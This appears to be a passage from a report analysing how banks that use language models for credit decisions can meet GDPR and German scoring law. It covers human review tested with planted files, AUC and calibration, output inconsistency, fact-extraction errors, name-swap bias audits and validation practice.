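The bank cannot work out c and w from its ordinary files, because it does not know which refusals are wrong. It can measure them by mixing invented or closed files with the real ones, some with a wrong result and some with a correct one, and making sure that no letter goes out for these test files. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of fictitious weapons to X-ray scans. The bank should tell its officers that it runs these tests, but not which files are tests.

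The planted errors have to resemble those the model makes. One summary might include a late payment that belongs to another customer, and another might omit the letter explaining why a payment was late. A third file might combine an excellent record with a score of 40. An officer who catches only the third kind of error is looking for odd scores without checking that the scores are right.

If officers catch 21 of 60 planted errors, their rate is 35 percent, and the true rate could plausibly be between 24 and 48 percent. If one in ten of the model's refusals is wrong, such officers would improve the decisions as long as they reversed fewer than about 4 percent of the correct refusals. Whether this is good enough for Article 22 is a legal question that can't be settled with a percentage. But a bank that tells a court its officers catch a third of the errors at least gives the judges something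 to assess, which Uber did not. If the officers catch almost none, the bank should treat its refusals as automated decisions, with all the duties that follow.

Even good officers will not detect a model that approves 50 percent of one group and 44 percent of another. The bank can plant pairs of files that differ only in the applicant's name, but if the two files in a pair go to different officers, neither officer will notice anything unusual. Someone has to compare the results for the groups as a whole.

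## Accuracy, consistency and discrimination in model scores

Comparing results across groups is part of a wider duty to check that a score works. In the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice called for appropriate statistical procedures, as few errors as possible and protection against discrimination. None of the rulings sets a numerical standard that a score must meet. In tests from 2025 and 2026, language models given only a file and an instruction predicted loan defaults less well than conventional models trained on past loans. Audits that change only a candidate's name have found biases that shrink or reverse between model generations.

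### What the rulings require

In paragraph 59 of the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU named discrimination as one of the particular risks of automated scoring. Drawing on recital 71, it called for "appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures" and for measures that minimise the risk of errors. Under paragraph 66, national laws that authorise automated decisions must impose these duties on controllers, along with a duty to correct inaccuracies.

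A bank that relies on contract or consent has no such law to follow. But recital 71 addresses controllers in general, so a court would probably expect much the same of the bank. It is still unclear how accurate a score has to be. In the passenger data case, the court accepted a system even though at least five in six of its hits were wrong, and Article 15 of the AI Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy.

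A prediction based on accurate data can still be inaccurate. Article 5(1)(d) GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, so if a bank has recorded another customer's late payment as Ana's, it has to correct the entry. It can't correct a prediction in the same way, because one outcome rarely shows whether the prediction was right. Suppose a model gives Ana a 20 percent risk of default and she repays every instalment. That doesn't prove the prediction wrong, since a 20 percent risk means that about 80 of every 100 such borrowers will repay. The bank can only check the figure against the results for many borrowers.

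### The German requirement of a statistical method

Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allowed a score only if the data behind it were demonstrably relevant to the predicted behaviour, according to a scientifically recognised mathematical-statistical method. Section 37a, which replaced it in November 2026, keeps this requirement. The new text, in the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), also bars companies from calculating scores with special categories of data (such as health data), age, sex, name, address, data from social networks, or payments into and out of bank accounts.

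The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected that an absolute ban on address and account data would endanger established fraud prevention and harm consumers. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026) partly addresses this objection by explaining that the section does not cover address checks against fraud. Lenders would find account data harder to do without, since a regular salary presumably helps to predict repayment. The committee excluded account data because they reveal so much about how a person lives. Laws that require lenders to consider income still apply, so a bank could get Ana's salary from a payslip.

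A bank that uses a language model would have to remove these data from Ana's letters too, starting with the name and address in the letterhead. It would also have to show that whatever remains, including her tone, is relevant to repayment.

A bank can still rely on contract or consent instead of section 37a, but the list of banned data remains relevant. According to the Datenschutzkonferenz, a company that processes data because it needs them for a contract must consider the list when judging whether the data are necessary.

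### Ranking borrowers and estimating their risk

Statisticians use "discrimination" for a model's ability to tell good risks from bad ones, which has nothing to do with unfair treatment. The customary measure in credit risk, as *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (2026) notes, is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid:

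AUC = (pairs in the right order + ½ × ties) / all pairs of one defaulter and one repayer

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example:

- Two borrowers defaulted, with predicted risks of 30 and 10 percent.
- Two borrowers repaid, with predicted risks of 20 and 5 percent.

The defaulter had the higher predicted risk in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75.

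Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk:

- The model gives 100 borrowers a 20 percent risk each, so about 20 should default.
- In fact 35 default, so the model understates their risk.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the bank halved every predicted risk, the order of the borrowers and the AUC would stay the same, but the predictions would be far too optimistic. A common summary divides borrowers into groups by predicted risk and averages the gaps:

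calibration error = Σ_g (n_g / N) × |predicted risk in group g − actual default rate in group g|

where n_g is the number of borrowers in group g and N is the total. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reports errors of 2 to 5 percentage points for a conventional model on records of home equity credit lines, and of half a point or less on simulated data.

Section 37a entitles people to learn how meaningful their particular probability value is. The Bundestag committee suggests using the Gini coefficient for this, which in credit scoring equals 2 × AUC − 1, so an AUC of 0.75 gives a Gini of 0.5. This is an odd choice because the coefficient describes the whole scoring system and is the same for every applicant, and few people would know how to interpret it. The committee also wants companies to compare the person's value with those of other parts of the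 population, which is more useful. The bank could help Ana most by telling her how many earlier borrowers with a similar score had failed to repay.

### How well language models predict

Three studies compared language models not specially trained for the task with conventional models trained on past cases. AlMarri and colleagues tested small open models on LendingClub loans. Datta and Prahallad (2026), in *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?*, gave Claude Sonnet 5 the records of 2,000 credit card clients, along with twelve examples that included their outcomes. *PHBench* (2026) tested predictions of which startups would raise a large funding round after their launch.

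| Study | Language model | AUC | Conventional model | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlMarri and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 2 9B, the best of three | 0.67 | LightGBM | 0.73 |
| Datta and Prahallad, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | Random forest | 0.79 |
| *PHBench*, 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 | Several trained models combined | 0.84 |

The figures can be compared only within a row, because some groups of people are easier to predict than others. On another set of credit data, *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* reports an AUC of 0.89 even for standard logistic regression, a simple method much like a scorecard. XGBoost, a more complex conventional model, scored less than 0.005 higher.

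*Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a first attempt to have GPT predict the outcomes of LendingClub loans reached an AUC of 0.505, barely better than guessing. When GPT's forecasts of each loan's return were combined with those of a conventional model, the best combination gave GPT's forecasts a weight of under 2 percent.

Claude Sonnet 5 did much better than that, and by one measure it beat the random forest, which averages many decision trees. It flagged 47 percent of the clients who later defaulted, compared with 37 percent for the forest. But it also flagged more people who paid. Worked out from the published rates, the results for the 2,000 clients were roughly these:

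| | Claude Sonnet 5 | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters flagged, out of 442 | 209 | 165 |
| Reliable clients wrongly flagged | 189 | 82 |

The language model caught 44 more defaulters but also produced 107 more false positives. A bank could similarly adjust the forest to catch more defaulters and accept more false positives. When Datta and Prahallad trained forests to give more weight to defaulters, the rarer group, one version caught 56 percent of them on a larger test set. About half of its flags were correct, much as with Claude.

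Adding the forest's predicted probability to the prompt raised Claude's AUC to 0.78, close to the forest's own 0.79. Giving Claude's answers to a forest made no significant difference, presumably because both worked from the same facts. Cutting the prompt from 23 facts to the eight that mattered most to the forest helped Claude find more defaulters. A bank therefore need not assume that following the GDPR's rule against collecting more data than necessary will make its predictions less accurate.

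All these tests used tabular data, for which language models are least useful. They do not show how much a letter explaining a late payment could improve a model's predictions. A bank that uses a language model to read such letters should test it with and without them, because the improvement may be too small to justify reading them.

### A language model trained on outcomes

The results look very different when a language model learns from the kind of data the bank holds. In *VRLLM*, Dou, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Llama 3.2 1B, on billions of records from the payments company Visa to recognise a rare kind of transaction that Visa does not disclose. They turned each record into text followed by a 1 if it was of that kind and a 0 if not, and trained the model to predict this last token.

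They did not ask the trained model for a score. They calculated one from the logits of the two possible tokens:

score = exp(z_1) / (exp(z_0) + exp(z_1))

where z_1 and z_0 are the logits of "1" and "0". They then calibrated the result and tested it on transactions from a later period. At a fixed rate of false positives, the model found 38.3 percent of the rare transactions. Visa's own production model found 37.5 percent and LightGBM 8.1 percent. The language model and the production model together found 45.9 percent.

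Dou and colleagues also gave 10,000 transactions to leading general-purpose models that had not been trained for the task. Newer generations did better overall, but at the same rate of false positives they found none of the rare transactions. This may be because a model asked for a number tends to return the same few round ones. If it scores many harmless payments at 90 and never scores anything higher, no threshold can separate the most suspicious payments from the harmless ones.

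The experiment shows that language models are not inherently unsuited to prediction, although classifying payments differs from judging people and few banks have billions of labelled records. How well a model predicts seems to depend largely on whether it was trained on real outcomes.

### The same file with a different result

A score can be reasonably accurate on average and still be unreliable for one person. The chance that two runs of the same file lead to different decisions is

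2 × p × (1 − p)

where p is the share of runs in which the person passes. In the earlier example Ana passed in 6 of 50 runs, so p is 0.12 and two runs would disagree about 21 percent of the time. For someone who passes in half of all runs, the figure is 50 percent. Averaging or a lower temperature helps, but a model that always returns the same score may simply repeat the same mistake.

Changes to the prompt can affect results more than chance does. Datta and Prahallad replaced Claude's twelve random examples with twelve that the random forest had found hardest to classify. Claude assessed the same 2,000 clients, but the share of defaulters it flagged fell from 47 to 35 percent, or by about 55 people. With twelve especially typical examples, the share was 40 percent. The AUC hardly changed in either case. Claude still ranked the clients in much the same order but set a different cutoff between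 good and bad risks, so a bank that monitored only the AUC would have missed the change.

Other changes made little difference. For instance, telling Claude to act like a random forest had no significant effect. The study used one set of examples for each variant and did not measure how much the answers varied between runs, so the size of these effects is uncertain. It also sent the clients' data in batches of 20. A bank that did this would have to check whether Ana's score depended on who else was in her batch.

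### Facts the model gets wrong

A language model can also introduce errors before it makes any prediction. It might read 1,900 euros of income as 1,200, assign a reminder to the wrong year, or write "two defaults" in a summary when the file shows two late payments. The bank would then have created inaccurate data about Ana, even if every document she sent was correct.

If a model extracts each fact correctly 99 percent of the time and a file contains 40 facts, the chance that it gets them all right is about 67 percent (0.99^40), assuming the errors are independent. About a third of the files would contain at least one mistake. Most of these mistakes would probably not change the decision, but some would, and the person affected would have no reason to suspect an error unless the bank showed her the extracted facts.

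The bank can check the model's entries more easily than predictions of repayment, because it doesn't have to wait years to see who repays. It needs employees to read a few hundred files carefully so that it can compare their entries with the model's. Some files should lack a document, such as a payslip, to test whether the model invents an income. The bank should weight errors by their consequences, since a misspelt employer's name matters much less than a payment record that belongs to someone else.

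### Changing only the name

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models for hiring bias, using more than 24,000 pairs of files for each. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points and its 2024 model favoured Black candidates by 0.61 points, while the study found no racial gap in its 2026 model. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, but models from 2024 onwards either favoured women or treated both sexes alike.

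This is good news for applicants, but an employer can't infer from a newer model's result how its own older model behaves, or how the next one will. Karvonen and Marks also found that the gaps depend on the rest of the prompt. A model that favours women is still biased, and a man it rejects because of his sex has the same right to equal treatment as a woman.

The wording of a job advert can change how a model scores candidates. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, adverts that stressed assertive qualities lowered the scores of female candidates, and adverts that stressed cooperative qualities partly reversed this. The effect came mainly from an explicit label stating the candidate's group. Real applications seldom contain such a label, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

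Testing only one kind of output can be misleading. The models in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) rated women as more qualified than otherwise identical men and were up to three times as likely to hire them, but recommended lower pay for them, in some cases around 89 cents for each dollar a man would get. A test of hiring decisions alone would have suggested that the models favoured women throughout. A bank would have the same problem if it checked who gets a loan but not the interest rate.

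*Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a version of each résumé without a name. One Gemini model scored an underqualified résumé lower when it had a name, whether the name suggested a Black, Hispanic or white candidate. Comparing only the named résumés would have missed this penalty. It affected all three groups, so it may not be discrimination, but it means the score depended on something irrelevant to the job.

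Evidence on loans is just as mixed. Tripathy and Buckmann found almost identical approval rates for typically white and typically Black names in one model, whereas Arcuschin and colleagues found gaps of up to 6 percentage points in others. A bank therefore has to test its own model and prompt on enough pairs of applications. Suppose the man gets the better result in 4 percent of pairs and the woman in 2 percent, a gap of 2 points. With 200 pairs, the margin of error is about 3.4 points, so the bank could easily conclude there is no bias. With 24,000 pairs, the margin is 0.3 points.

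Name tests also can't detect indirect discrimination. If the bank removes Ana's name before scoring, as section 37a requires, changing the name will have no effect. The model could still penalise a turn of phrase or a gap in employment that is more common in one group. To detect this, the bank has to compare results for real applicants by group, which requires data on sex and age that it is not allowed to use for the score. The Bundestag committee states that the section does not affect other uses of these data, so it should not in itself prevent such a check. The bank would still need a separate legal basis.

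### Is a requested number a statistical procedure?

As of early December 2026, Section 37a had been in force for only two weeks, so courts had yet to decide whether a language model's answer can meet the section's requirement of a recognised method. The committee expected the section to affect about a dozen companies, which suggests it had credit agencies in mind, not every lender with access to a language model.

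A language model's probabilities are about text, which weakens the argument a supplier could make that the model is statistical because it learned from data and chooses every token according to a probability. When a model returns "54" in 51 percent of runs, the 51 percent is the probability that it writes "54" and does not measure how often such borrowers repay. More importantly, the section requires proof that the data are relevant to the behaviour the company wants to predict, and general training on text does not provide this proof, however mathematical the training is.

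The Visa model comes much closer, because it learned from known outcomes and its makers tested it on later ones. A bank could also calibrate the scores of a language model that was not trained on such outcomes. It would have the model score thousands of past applicants, find the share in each score range who had defaulted, and convert a score of 54 into the default rate for its range. This is an ordinary statistical procedure, and the AUC would measure how well the raw scores separated applicants who defaulted from those who did not. But the bank still could not show that each kind of information in the letters was relevant. It would avoid this problem if it used the model only to extract facts for a conventional score.

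### What validation would involve

The bank first has to fix the model version, the prompt with any examples, the settings and the number of runs.

The bank then needs to test the system on applicants whose outcomes it knows and whose records were not used to build it. These applicants should come from a later period, because a model that fits past years may fail when the economy changes. *CredWise* (2026), a design for credit decisions, trained a conventional model on loans from 2007 to 2016, adjusted it with those from 2017 and tested it on those from 2018. Public records like these carry an extra risk when testing a language model, which may have been trained on them, so the bank's own recent files are safer.

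These files show whether the people the bank accepted repaid, but not whether those it refused would have. If the bank tests the model only on accepted applicants, it learns little about the people the model would turn down. It could approve a small random sample of applicants just below the threshold and see whether they repay. This costs money when they default, but it is the most direct way to find out whether the threshold is in the right place.

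The results should include the AUC, the calibration error, the share of files whose outcome changes between runs, and the same figures for a simple scorecard. If the scorecard performs equally well, the bank will struggle to call the language model an appropriate procedure, because its scores are much harder to explain.

The bank also has to break the results down by group. *Verbrauchergerechtes Scoring* (2018), a report by Germany's advisory council on consumer affairs (SVRV), had already called for this, arguing that a score's predictive power should be stable across social groups. It also warned against carelessly using a score for a purpose it wasn't made for, such as choosing tenants with a score meant for loans. Differences are harder to detect in small groups. If 20 percent of 400 borrowers with similar scores default, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. For a group of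 50 with the same default rate, it is about 11 points, so a serious difference could go unnoticed for years.

Finally, the bank has to repeat the tests after every change to the model or the prompt, and it should compare individual results as well as totals. If an update moves 30 of 1,000 test applicants from acceptance to refusal and another 30 from refusal to acceptance, the share of refusals stays the same and the AUC may too, but 60 people get a different answer. The bank should be able to say whether the new answers are better.
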